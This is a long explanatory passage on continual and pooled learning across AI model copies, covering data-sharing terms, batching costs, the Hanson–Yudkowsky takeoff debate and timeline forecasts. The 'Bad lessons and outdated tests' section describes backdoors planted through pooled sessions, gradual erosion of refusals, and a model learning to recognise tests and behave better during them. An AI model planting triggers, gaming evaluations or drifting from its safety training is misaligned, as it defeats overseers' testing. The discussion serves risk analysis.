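AI developers have already offered small discounts to customers who share their data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes an offer of up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models, and ten million on its smaller ones, to eligible organizations that share their traffic. Customers on its Enterprise plan cannot share theirs. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* invites firms to contribute their sessions with Claude Code, which Anthropic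 may keep for up to two years. In 2025 Anthropic gave participating firms 30 per cent off input tokens for its mid-sized models, or 90 cents per million, so a firm that sent a billion input tokens a month would have saved $900 a month. The current terms list no discount. Savings of this size may persuade a start-up to share its data, but they are unlikely to persuade a bank to reveal its lending methods.

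How customers would respond to pressure is harder to judge. The dispute over Fable 5 came close to testing this, since Anthropic offered a better model on condition that customers gave up some privacy, and Anthropic, rather than its customers, backed down. But customers had an alternative, because OpenAI was offering its best models to approved businesses without storing anything. The storage rule also gave customers little in return, whereas a pool would give them a better model.

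If an AI company sells the pooled model to everyone, though, each firm does best by using it and contributing nothing. The company could prevent this only by reserving the model for contributors, which is the kind of pressure Patel predicts.

### Bad lessons and outdated tests

A pool that spreads one user's good lesson to everyone can also spread a bad one. Patel asks how developers would stop a user from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular cue. An engineer who finds a harmful entry in a shared library of notes can delete it, but nobody can reliably remove a single lesson from a model's weights.

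Screening the data could protect the pool from an attacker, but a screen catches only what its designers thought to look for. Dilution could also help, since one attacker's sessions would be a tiny part of the pool, but it may fail if the attacker sends the same lesson from thousands of accounts. The pool is also meant to preserve rare lessons, and a method that can keep one dentist's rare lesson among those of ten thousand copies would probably keep an attacker's lesson too. Patel knows of little research on how to keep a model well behaved while its weights keep changing.

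A model can also become less safe without an attacker. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a programming assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will learn that people who object usually deserve help, and over thousands of conversations it will refuse less and less. The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible, since Composer also learned habits its developers did not intend. New lessons could also make a model forget its safety training, as they can any other ability.

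Safety testing today relies on a model's weights staying fixed. A developer or a government institute tests a model, and the results apply until the next version. If the model learns while people use it, the results describe an earlier version of it. Testing it constantly could make the problem worse, because the model might learn to recognize tests and behave better during them.

This is a strong objection to a model that changes with every conversation, but a weaker one to the overnight procedure. A model that updates once a night stays the same all day, so the company can run automatic tests on each version before releasing it, as Cursor does every few hours. If something goes wrong, the company can go back to the previous day's weights, though it would lose the good lessons along with the bad one. It would also have to compare each version with the original model, not just the previous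 one. If the share of dangerous requests that the model refused fell by a tenth of a percentage point a night, no single night's change would look alarming, but the share would be 36 points lower after a year.

Automatic tests are unlikely to find a backdoor, since the testers don't know the cue that triggers it. The tests also cannot replace the experts who spend time probing whether a model will help with biological weapons. The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it needs a full new evaluation, keeping detailed logs of what it learned, and separating the parts that hold safe behaviour from the parts that learn. It also suggests looking inside the model after each batch of updates to check that the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. None of these methods is fully developed. Patel concludes that, for regulators, monthly or quarterly inspections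 would make more sense than one large test before release.

### The cost of separate weights

A firm that wants a model to learn from its work without sharing the lessons could have its own set of weights. This is expensive because of the way AI companies run models.

To produce one token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the calculations for a single user. AI companies therefore serve many users in a batch, so the chips can read the weights once to produce the next token for everyone in it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, compares batching to a train service in which a train leaves about every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full.

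Pope works out how many passengers the train needs. Let *N* be the number of weights in the model, *A* the number it uses for any one token, and *B* the number of sequences in the batch, where a sequence is one conversation or one agent's work. If the chips can read *M* weights and do *C* multiplications per second, then

time to read the weights = *N* / *M*

time to calculate = *B* × *A* / *C*

With a small batch, the reading takes longer and the processors sit idle. The two times are equal when

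*B* = (*C* / *M*) × (*N* / *A*)

On most AI chips *C* / *M* is about 300, and it has stayed fairly steady across generations. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. For DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, Pope takes the fraction to be one eighth, so *N* / *A* is 8 and the batch should have at least 2,400 sequences. Patel's figure for how much simultaneous work a separate set of weights needs comes from this calculation. It is probably too low, because Pope also says that the model uses 37 billion of about 700 billion weights, which would make the batch about 5,700, and that companies usually use batches two or three times the calculated minimum.

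A single user with a private set of weights has a batch of one. The chips must still read all the weights for each token, so on this calculation the token costs about 2,400 times as much as in a full batch. In practice the difference is smaller when contexts are long, because the chips must read each user's context separately even in a full batch. Patel puts the difference at 100 times or more, and Pope says it can reach a thousand.

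Ten thousand copies with identical weights fill about four batches, but if each copy adjusts its own weights during the day, each runs as a batch of one. It is therefore far cheaper to keep the copies identical during the day and train one model on their combined records than to let them diverge and merge them at night.

Adapters avoid most of the penalty. An adapter is a small set of extra weights for one customer that works on top of a shared model, so the chips still read the shared model once for everyone. Adapters are a good solution if a customer's lessons fit into one, but nobody knows whether months of experience in a complicated job would fit.

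Large organizations could afford their own full sets of weights. By Pope's estimate, a system with a batch of about 2,000 produces around 128,000 tokens a second, or 11 billion a day if it runs continuously. A bank with thousands of agents working at once might keep such a system busy, but a dentist with one booking agent could not. Unless adapters or notes are enough, the dentist will have to share a model with other customers to get one that learns from work. The bank can pay to keep its lessons to itself, and those lessons are probably worth more than the dentist's.

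## Would the step be sudden, and would one company pull ahead?

An AI company that found a way around these obstacles first could keep its lead only if lessons passed much more easily between copies of its own AI than between companies. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, an AI research group, argued about a very similar question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008.

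### The 2008 debate about sharing

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, and might go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks. Hanson expected growth to be spread across many AIs, their owners and the firms they traded with. Knowledge and skills would be for sale, so an improvement made anywhere would soon help everyone, and the whole economy would speed up together.

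Yudkowsky objected that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. In 2008 a programmer could get raw data, such as a database of chess games, but couldn't buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. Yudkowsky expected this to continue because AI researchers used so many different designs. Even if two AIs ran the same code, once each had formed its own concept of an apple, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to pass on, since each would fit only one design. An AI would therefore keep most of its gains to itself, along with the further gains they made possible.

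Hanson replied three days later in a post called *Shared AI Wins*. He argued that new technologies start out in many forms and then converge on a standard, which lets developers share parts, and that people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. He also thought that AI would need a huge number of small pieces of knowledge and that its overall design would matter less. If so, AI as a whole could improve very fast, but one project could hardly leave the others behind. Hanson argued that Yudkowsky's scenario required a long series of brilliant design ideas that nobody else had. Twenty ideas that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a million times, and Hanson thought even that would fall far short. Yudkowsky answered that even if no AI pulled ahead of the others, the AIs together could still pull ahead of people.

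Two years before the debate, in the mailing-list discussion *Two draft papers*, Hanson set out what one AI would need to pull ahead. It would have to produce knowledge far more effectively than everyone else and share it vastly more easily within itself than with outsiders. A modest advantage would not be enough. People already share ideas within their own heads much more easily than with one another, yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people, because one person produces so little compared with everyone else.

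AI companies now come much closer to meeting Hanson's conditions. As Hinton argues, copies of a model can share far more than people can by talking. A company running a million copies also produces far more than one person thinking alone. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2008 by making an exception for agents of a single design that were deliberately built to trade what they learned, which includes copies that pool their lessons.

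*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate began, calls Hanson the clear winner on sharing. Developers have converged on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps people who build language, speech and image models. Developers also reuse parts of one network in another. Some commenters disagree. One says language models cannot exchange knowledge directly and can only train on each other's outputs. Another says developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything.

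Both sides are partly right, because methods and learned content spread differently. Methods spread quickly through the industry, as Hanson expected. Weights combine well only between models that share an ancestor, and often not even then. The leading companies also keep their weights secret. Written notes can pass between companies, as when Cai and colleagues gave agents libraries built by other firms' models. A pool of notes would therefore tend to produce the broad growth Hanson described, while a pool held in secret weights would make it easier for one company to pull ahead.

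Hanson also made a historical argument when the two debated in person in 2011. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because the rivals had little way to copy or trade with them. When farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers taking over territory and half from local people copying and interbreeding with them. The first places to industrialize gained a lead, but they depended on a larger economy and others could copy them. In these cases, the first movers gained least when others could copy them most easily, though three cases are too few to establish a law.

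### One missing method

The change could be sudden even with several rivals close together, if a single missing method is holding them all back. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from January 2026, makes this case. An overhang is ability or resources that build up unused until something releases them.

According to the essay, models already have two kinds of memory that are better than a person's. Their weights hold more facts and skills than anyone could acquire in several lifetimes. On a test of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates score around 70 per cent, and the leading models had already passed 90. The context window holds far more than a person can keep in mind, but nothing passes from it to the weights. A developer who found a good way to connect the two would only have to get the model to keep what it already learns and loses every day, without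 having to teach it to reason or understand a workplace. Greenblatt's comparison of a brain's lifetime of computing with a training run suggests a hardware overhang as well.

One of the essay's candidates for the missing method is Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024. It contains a small memory network that changes its own weights as the model reads, with the largest changes when the text is surprising. On a test of combining facts scattered through a long text, a version trained for the task stayed above 90 per cent accuracy at a million tokens. The largest version had only 760 million weights, so nobody knows whether the design would work in a leading model. Giving each user a separate memory network would also break up the batches that make models cheap to run. The essay therefore predicts that weight learning will appear first where a company can compute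 an update once and share it among many users, which would suit a pool better than a private assistant.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also thinks the obstacle could vanish quickly. In a comment reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he writes that this sort of limit holds "until one day someone discovers a magic trick". His example is using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step before they answer. Patel had used the same example to argue that progress is slow, because this simple-sounding idea took two years to work out, from the launch of GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Mowshowitz replies that most of those two years were spent having the idea and committing to it, and that building it took about four months once people knew it worked. Amodei seems to lean the same way. Transformer quotes his August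 2025 remark that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems".

After the breakthrough of reasoning models, progress looked more like faster growth than a sudden jump. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete with 50% success, based on how long the tasks take people. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, but from 2024 the pace appears to have quickened to every four or five months, which many people credit to reinforcement learning. At the old rate the length roughly tripled in a year, and at the new rate it rises about sixfold. The overhang essay offers reasoning models as a precedent for what continual learning might do, but that precedent supports faster progress better than an overnight change.

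Models may also be missing more than one thing. A commenter on the essay thinks the main shortage is data. The long texts that models train on are mostly books, documents and unrelated snippets joined together, and hardly any show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. The commenter suspects that Titans could already learn continually, in a crude way, if developers trained it on such records. Large companies could probably afford to collect them. But they would build the collection gradually, and a model trained on the first part would presumably learn only a little on the job.

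### Partial versions and quick copies

Patel expects this kind of gradual progress. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares continual learning to in-context learning, which developers have kept improving since GPT-3. Patel thinks the first products sold as continual learning will be real advances but far short of what people can do. He concedes that if a complete solution appeared from nowhere, its owner would win outright. With a partial one, rivals can try the feature, work out how it was built, and release a slightly better version. Rumours between labs and staff who change jobs would help them.

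Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, also expects many intermediate stages, in which companies retrain a model every week and later every day on a growing share of records from real work. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer already resembles this. But Kokotajlo thinks AI systems doing AI research will speed up these stages. A commenter on Patel's December essay suggests that 5 to 15 years of progress at the current pace might then take one to three. Engineers would still see a series of small improvements, but a customer who looked once a year might well call the change sudden.

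Rivals can copy a method quickly. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, with a description of how it was trained. But a rival that copies a learning method in four months does not get the experience that the first company has gathered with it in that time.

### Learning at the speed of the world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that gathering experience is the slow part, and disputes the view that AIs doing AI research inside a data center will become superhuman at everything within a year or so. Reed's reasoning is that nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and that for most tasks the material to practise on does not exist. Programming is an exception, because code is text and the internet is full of it. For most other work the internet has only descriptions and advice, so even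 a model that needs fewer examples would have none to learn from. Reed compares learning from descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Reed also doubts that AIs could make up the shortage with simulations, because they would have no reliable way to tell whether they were improving. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so an AI that trained against such graders might raise its score without getting better at the job. Some information also comes into existence only when people act. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product that has never been on sale, and the customers themselves may not know. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game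 of about 12 hours, and finds the plans useless about five minutes into the game.

The step could be sudden if the AIs in the data center invented a nearly perfect method of learning and then picked up everything else within moments of being released. Reed thinks they could not find such a method without varied real problems to test it on, which evolution had. But people learn tax law and driving even though evolution never tested brains on either, which suggests a learning method can work on kinds of problems it was not tested on.

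Developers can likewise test a learning method on unfamiliar invented tasks, as Asawa and colleagues do. This objection doesn't affect the rest of Reed's argument. However well an AI learned, it would still have to wait to find out whether a filling lasted or a product sold. So even if the method appeared suddenly, as it could, much of the knowledge gained with it would come only as fast as the work produced results.

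If Reed is right, experience from real work is the scarce input, and a company with many customers has experience that rivals cannot copy from a published paper.

### Patel's two views of the leader

In December 2025 Patel expected partial versions, quick copying and diminishing returns from extra copies to keep any company from pulling far ahead. By August 2026 Patel's emphasis had changed. In the eight predictions on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that once models learn from use, "the returns to being ahead will accelerate", because the best model will attract more and harder work, and the feedback will improve it further.

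The growth model from earlier suggests that a head start would matter more when *b* × *g* is higher. If two companies follow the same curve four months apart, with the invented numbers from the table, the first has about 40 per cent more experience when the second starts. With *b* × *g* at 0.5, the gap shrinks to about 10 per cent after five years. At 1, it stays at 40 per cent. At 1.5, the leader has seven times its rival's experience by the time its own has grown to 100 times its starting level.

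That calculation treats the companies as separate, but they compete for the same customers. A slightly better model might take most of a rival's business, so the amount of experience one company gains could depend much more on its model's quality than the industry's total depends on quality overall. A leader could then pull ahead even if total demand for AI grew slowly. The lead would also be fragile, because customers could leave just as fast for a better model.

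Patel thinks customers will find it harder to switch AI companies. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. But once a model has spent months learning how a firm works, Patel expects replacing it to be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, which would let the AI company charge much more. Amodei has compared AI companies to cloud computing providers, which sell similar services but earn high profits, and Patel attributes those profits to the cost of moving from one cloud to another.

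But lock-in also protects the companies that are behind. A firm tied to the second-best model will not move to the best one, so the model's maker keeps both the customer and the experience gained from serving it. Several cloud providers have remained large for years. Patel's two views are therefore mostly compatible, since rivals could copy the early versions within months and a few companies could later each keep their own customers. The views still conflict over whether more use brings diminishing or accelerating returns, and the August predictions do not explain why the diminishing returns described in December would stop mattering.

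Patel also expects companies to release their best models sooner. Patel says Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from use, a company that waited that long would lose four months of learning, and a competitor with a worse model could use the time to catch up. The pressure to release early would be strongest when rivals were close, and whoever released first would benefit, even if another lab had a better model in private.

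### Can customers avoid being locked in?

*Coasean economics of agent swarms*, the Pathways AI essay that imagines departments pooling their agents' lessons, predicts that large firms will have more power than the AI companies. The firms own most of the valuable data that models have not yet seen. Many also combine models from several AI companies, because each makes up for the others' weaknesses, and training the same lessons into each model's weights would mean paying for the training several times. Large firms are also slow to adopt new models because their approval processes take time. The essay says many had introduced something like GPT-5.3 but nothing later. This slow adoption makes the company with the best model less likely to get the most experience.

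Some firms are training their own models. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes how Thomson Reuters takes a strong open model and continues its training on the company's own data. It had first tried commercial models with light additional training, which made them better at the chosen tasks and worse at others. The programming system of C3 AI, a business software company, does not appear in public training data. Models that could look up the relevant information passed 11 per cent of the company's internal coding tests. Adding tools and agents raised this to around 60 per cent, but each response took about two minutes.

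These firms have good reason to want their knowledge in a model's weights, and open models let them put it there without depending on one AI company. Doing so requires engineers and a lot of data, so the dentist would probably still be locked in. Reed suggests that AI companies might respond by taking over whole lines of business, one industry at a time, to get the experience directly. The Pathways AI essay considers a similar possibility less likely, because existing firms already have the local knowledge.

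### Search engines, chatbots and cars

Search engines are the best precedent for a lasting lead. Google has handled roughly nine in ten of the world's searches for well over a decade, and it uses people's clicks to improve its results. In 2024 the US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and found that it received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. The advantage was greatest for rare queries. In one analysis of phrases typed into Google and Microsoft's Bing, 93 per cent appeared only on Google. A pool of AI lessons would have the same kind of advantage in jobs that involve many different rare problems.

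But Google also paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, so its market share does not show how much the data was worth. When the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep using it. The economists also estimated that giving Microsoft Google's data on queries and clicks might have only a limited effect on market shares. Habit and default settings seem to explain a good deal of Google's lead.

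Chatbots are evidence against one company pulling ahead. ChatGPT has had an enormous number of users since soon after its launch in 2022, yet Google and Anthropic have repeatedly released models as good as OpenAI's or better. In the December essay, Patel cites chat use as one of several supposed advantages that did little to reduce competition, but gives no figures. The case is a weak test of pooled learning, because the models' weights were not updated from each day's conversations and most business data was off limits. It does show that more users do not guarantee a lead when a company can learn only a little from each of them.

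Self-driving cars are a better test, since companies do train their systems on recorded driving. Tesla had sold millions of cars that could send back data from the road, while Google's sister company Waymo had a fleet of about 1,500 robotaxis in 2025. Yet Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, while Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Tesla's far larger fleet was not enough to put it ahead, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of data, because Waymo's cars had more sensors and relied on detailed maps.

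## What dates have people given?

Almost all the dates people have given are for continual learning rather than pooling. These dates matter because copies must be able to learn at work before a company can pool much of what they learn there. But someone who predicts that AIs will learn on the job by 2032 usually hasn't said when thousands of copies will combine their lessons.

The best-known dates come from an exchange in June 2025. Patel (2025) gave even odds that AIs will learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. Kokotajlo replied in a comment that the even-odds date should be the end of 2028. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published the scenario AI 2027, in which a company updates its model's weights every day from January 2027. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expects a solution to on-the-job learning sooner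 than either Patel or Kokotajlo does, and Karpathy expects one to take about a decade.

| Who | When | What will happen | By when | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2023 | Copies of one model together gain 2,500 years of learning a day | 2030 | An estimate | Growth in computing |
| "AI superorganisms" scenario | April 2025 | Swarms of agents combine their notes, and AI later outweighs people in influence | From August 2025; early 2027 | None | Today's models are enough if people organize them well |
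| AI 2027 | April 2025 | A company updates its model's weights daily, then gives agents shared memories | January 2027; March 2027 | None for these steps | AIs speed up AI research |
| Patel | June 2025 | AIs learn any white-collar job as well as people do | 2032 | 50% | Seven years is a long time in AI |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | End of 2028 | 50% | AIs will automate AI research first |
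| Lambert | August 2025 | Models pick up context so well that it seems "magical" | Early 2027 | None | Longer contexts and more computing |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents overcome several weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About 2035 | None | The number of problems left |
| Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 | "Probably" | An insider's judgment |
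| Patel | December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | 2030 to 2035 | "May" | In-context learning also improved gradually |
| Patel | December 2025 | Billions of humanlike AIs copy and merge what they learn | 2035 to 2045 | None | Software is easy to copy |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context clearly turn out to be good enough | "Within the year" | None | New models arrive every few months |

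### The few dates for pooling

Steinhardt's figure for 2030 is an estimate of how much copies of a model could learn if they shared everything. It is not a forecast of when a company will find a good way to do the sharing.

AI 2027 includes several kinds of pooling. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its model Agent-2 almost continuously, and each day's version learns from data that the previous day's version produced. But the tasks are mostly video games, programming and research, and OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, so customers' work plays little part. In March 2027 OpenBrain gives its next model, Agent-3, a long-term memory made of lists of numbers instead of text. Some of these memory banks serve a single task, while others serve all the agents that work for one company or do one type of job, such as programming. This amounts to an experience library that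 people cannot read. By June OpenBrain is running 250,000 copies of Agent-3. AI 2027 lists copying and merging among the copies' advantages over human staff but doesn't explain how the merging works.

The dates in AI 2027 are also not even-odds dates. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. When AI 2027 was published, its authors' medians for that event (the dates by which they thought the chance was 50 per cent) ranged from 2028 to 2030. The single years they thought most likely were 2027 and 2028. The medians are later because progress could be much slower than expected, but not much faster than in a story that begins at the time of publication and ends within three years. The authors also thought events during 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than they had written.

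The other scenario from April 2025 relies entirely on written notes. It describes an "AI superorganism", a swarm of agents, possibly millions, that changes its own structure with little human direction. The first swarms would appear from August 2025 and find new ways to combine their agents' notes. This would require no major advance in the models. By early 2027, AI would have more influence over the future of civilization than people have.

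One commenter thought this was too fast, because in AI 2027 similar groups form during 2027, after agents can complete tasks alone that would take a person months. The commenter also objected that nobody can measure when the "collective effective intelligence" of AIs overtakes that of people. The author had already conceded that no benchmark would show when this happened, and had offered the dates as a starting point for discussion. The prediction about notes is easier to check than the one about influence, but it doesn't specify how well the swarms must combine the notes.

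Patel has given the most direct date for pooling. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes billions of humanlike AIs that can "copy and merge all their learnings", which Patel expects "in the next decade or two". That range, from now to about 2045, is too wide to be of much use for planning.

In the June essay, Patel treated learning and pooling as practically one event. Patel accepted that an AI which learned like a person would bring at least a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, so 2032 was the even-odds date for that too. This assumes that merging the lessons is easy once each copy can learn. A pool across the whole economy would probably come later, because researchers have had trouble merging models and firms are reluctant to share their data. Weaker pools already exist, since agents share notes and Cursor trains one model on all its users' sessions.

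### Why Patel and Kokotajlo differ by four years

Patel and Kokotajlo agree about much of what will happen before AIs learn on the job. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding the receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. Kokotajlo thought this was about as hard as the work of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. He expected a superhuman coder in early 2028, and said continual learning was his only serious disagreement with Patel.

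Patel saw no obvious way to build lasting learning into current models. But GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, so he thought it plausible that researchers would find one in another seven years. Kokotajlo replied that once AIs can do all the programming, they will speed up work on better algorithms, which will help automate the rest of AI research. A learning method that seems due in 2032 would then arrive later in the same year as the superhuman coder.

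As a rough calculation, suppose that at the start of 2028 the problem still needs five years of work at the usual pace, so people alone would solve it at the end of 2032. To solve it by the end of 2028, research would have to go five times as fast on average. In AI 2027, AIs speed up algorithmic progress to three times the usual pace in January 2027, four times in March and ten times by June, so Kokotajlo's date fits the scenario. If AIs only doubled the speed, the solution would come in mid-2030, about halfway between the two forecasts.

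Patel doubts that AIs could automate this research before they can learn on the job. In the December essay, Patel calls it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. AI companies pay for training in web browsing and in building financial models in Excel, which an automated researcher wouldn't need. Patel infers from this that the companies expect their models to remain poor at picking up such skills at work.

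The second argument is fairly weak, because a company that expected to automate research in two years would still want to sell a model that was good at Excel in the meantime. The first is stronger, but an AI may be able to do research without learning as a child does, since it can run many experiments and measure the results. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Those tests covered only tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show that a model could find an entirely new approach to learning.

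In June 2025, Greenblatt, like Kokotajlo, expected AIs to automate AI research before they could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people. But Greenblatt's median for "things going crazy" was roughly 2032, the same year as Patel's. Someone can therefore accept Kokotajlo's argument and still expect a later date than Kokotajlo does, if they think automated research is further away.

Patel's even-odds date also comes from an unusual distribution, in which the chance of a breakthrough in any given year falls after about 2030. Developers have been increasing the computing used to train leading models more than fourfold a year. Patel thinks this must stop around 2030, because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that can go into training. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms. Patel calls this "this decade or bust". If the method has not arrived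 by the early 2030s, Patel would move the date back by more than a year or two, because the wait could last into the 2040s.

### Revisions in 2026

Kokotajlo's date for continual learning depends on when AIs automate research, so changes in that forecast affect it. The AI Futures Project now forecasts an automated coder, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. So Kokotajlo's expectations for coding had moved later by well over a year after June 2025, and then moved most of the way back.

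The main reason was that programming agents had improved faster than the two expected. Kokotajlo had thought that the length of tasks AIs can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and he changed this to every four months. He also reduced the length of task an automated coder must handle from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

A later revision by the AI Futures Project (2026) made the forecasts slightly earlier again. It estimates that AI has progressed 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in AI 2027. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group also added a method based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. If AI makes them *u* times as fast, the simplest version assumes that the gain, *u* − 1, doubles at a steady rate:

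months to wait = doubling time × log₂((*u* at the goal − 1) / (*u* now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that this gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 100% to 1,900%, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The answer depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic employees estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as fast. With that figure and Kokotajlo's other numbers, the wait is 13 months. A study by METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Taken at face value, it implies a wait of 33 to 44 months. People who agree on how fast AI is improving could therefore still give dates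 two and a half years apart.

Neither revision restates Kokotajlo's date for continual learning, but it has probably not moved far. A reader of the AI Futures Project's later revision calculated that Kokotajlo's median for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away, which puts it in the first half of 2029 at the latest. An AI that good could presumably learn a new job about as well as an expert can. The same reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together. Lifland found this somewhat concerning, because one might expect two people who share a model and look at the same evidence to converge.

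The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. It would expect later dates if governments or companies slowed AI development, and so would anyone who relied on its reasoning about continual learning.

Greenblatt has moved in the same direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that AIs will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 per cent to a bit below 30, but warned that such guesses are unstable. On Kokotajlo's argument, a higher chance of automation by then also makes an early date for continual learning more likely.

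### A survey of safety researchers

A 2026 survey asked AI safety researchers about continual learning. Ten people responded, and one asked the organizers not to publish their own answers. The others included staff at METR and Redwood Research, two doctoral students and an undergraduate on a research fellowship, and four people who stayed anonymous. The organizers call the survey low-effort and say a better one would include more established experts.

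Seven people estimated the chance that continual learners would be in widespread use within three years. Five put it below 50 per cent, and three of those put it below 30. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. With so few respondents, these answers are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. The wide disagreement is more informative, because the respondents all think about the subject and had read the same draft essays on it.

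Some of the disagreement came from the survey's wording. In two comments, people complained that its definition of continual learning seemed to exclude a model that writes skill files for itself, and one respondent thought the definition was too loose to support any prediction. Another gave a 40 per cent chance of widespread use, but would have given 65 per cent if asked about working prototypes that cost, unreliability or security concerns kept out of general use.

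Respondents also disagreed about how close continual learning is. One expected it to take 10 to 15 years. Another suggested it might be much closer than the organizers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a good deal through common code and skill files. Such sharing is a form of pooling, though it works through notes.

Four of the six people who answered thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners. The survey defined an AI as transformative if it could do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs, or that earn more than half of the world's wages.

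### Prediction markets

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that users write, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The most precise question about learning in the weights is Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena ranks models using votes from people who compare their answers. On May 9, 2026, the market had 12 traders and a probability of 57 per cent.

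The answer is yes only if, before January 1, 2028, a top-ten model is publicly available in a version that changes its own weights during or after users' sessions. The updates must be automatic and build on one another. Looking up stored notes does not count, nor does training that someone starts by hand or that happens only once a week.

A private assistant would meet these rules more easily than a pooled system. A model that kept a separate adapter for each user would count, even if it never passed anything from one user to another. A company that trained one shared model overnight on every user's sessions might not, because the question's author ruled out any schedule slower than updating during or after sessions. The price of 57 per cent therefore doesn't measure the chance of pooling, and the market could resolve to no even after a company had begun to pool lessons every night.

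A companion question, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, had three traders and stood at 25 per cent on March 25, 2026. Its title and closing date point to the end of 2026, but its rules give the same deadline as the other question, January 1, 2028. The author seems to have copied the rules without changing the date. The traders presumably went by the title, since otherwise the two prices should have been about the same.

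An older Manifold market covered progress more generally. *Will there by [sic] a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* requires a major new idea, not just larger models. The idea must work in general language models, be widely accepted, and be used in models that the public can try. An idea that makes a model better at learning from its context can qualify, even if no weights change. The market's probability was 39 per cent on October 14, 2025, and 40 per cent two weeks later, when it had 12 traders.

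Only one of these markets bears closely on whether learning would compound. Interrobang, a Manifold user, asked "Will ASI be achieved less than a year after continual learning?" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The market stood at 33 per cent on June 9, 2026, again with 12 traders. That suggests some support for a very fast explosion, but superintelligence could also come from automated AI research, so a yes would not show that pooling had caused it.

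Prices from a dozen people betting play money are weak evidence, and a single confident trader can move them a lot. On the question about 2028, one trader offered to bet 10,000 units of play money on "no" at even odds, and the question's author described themselves as a small trader by comparison.

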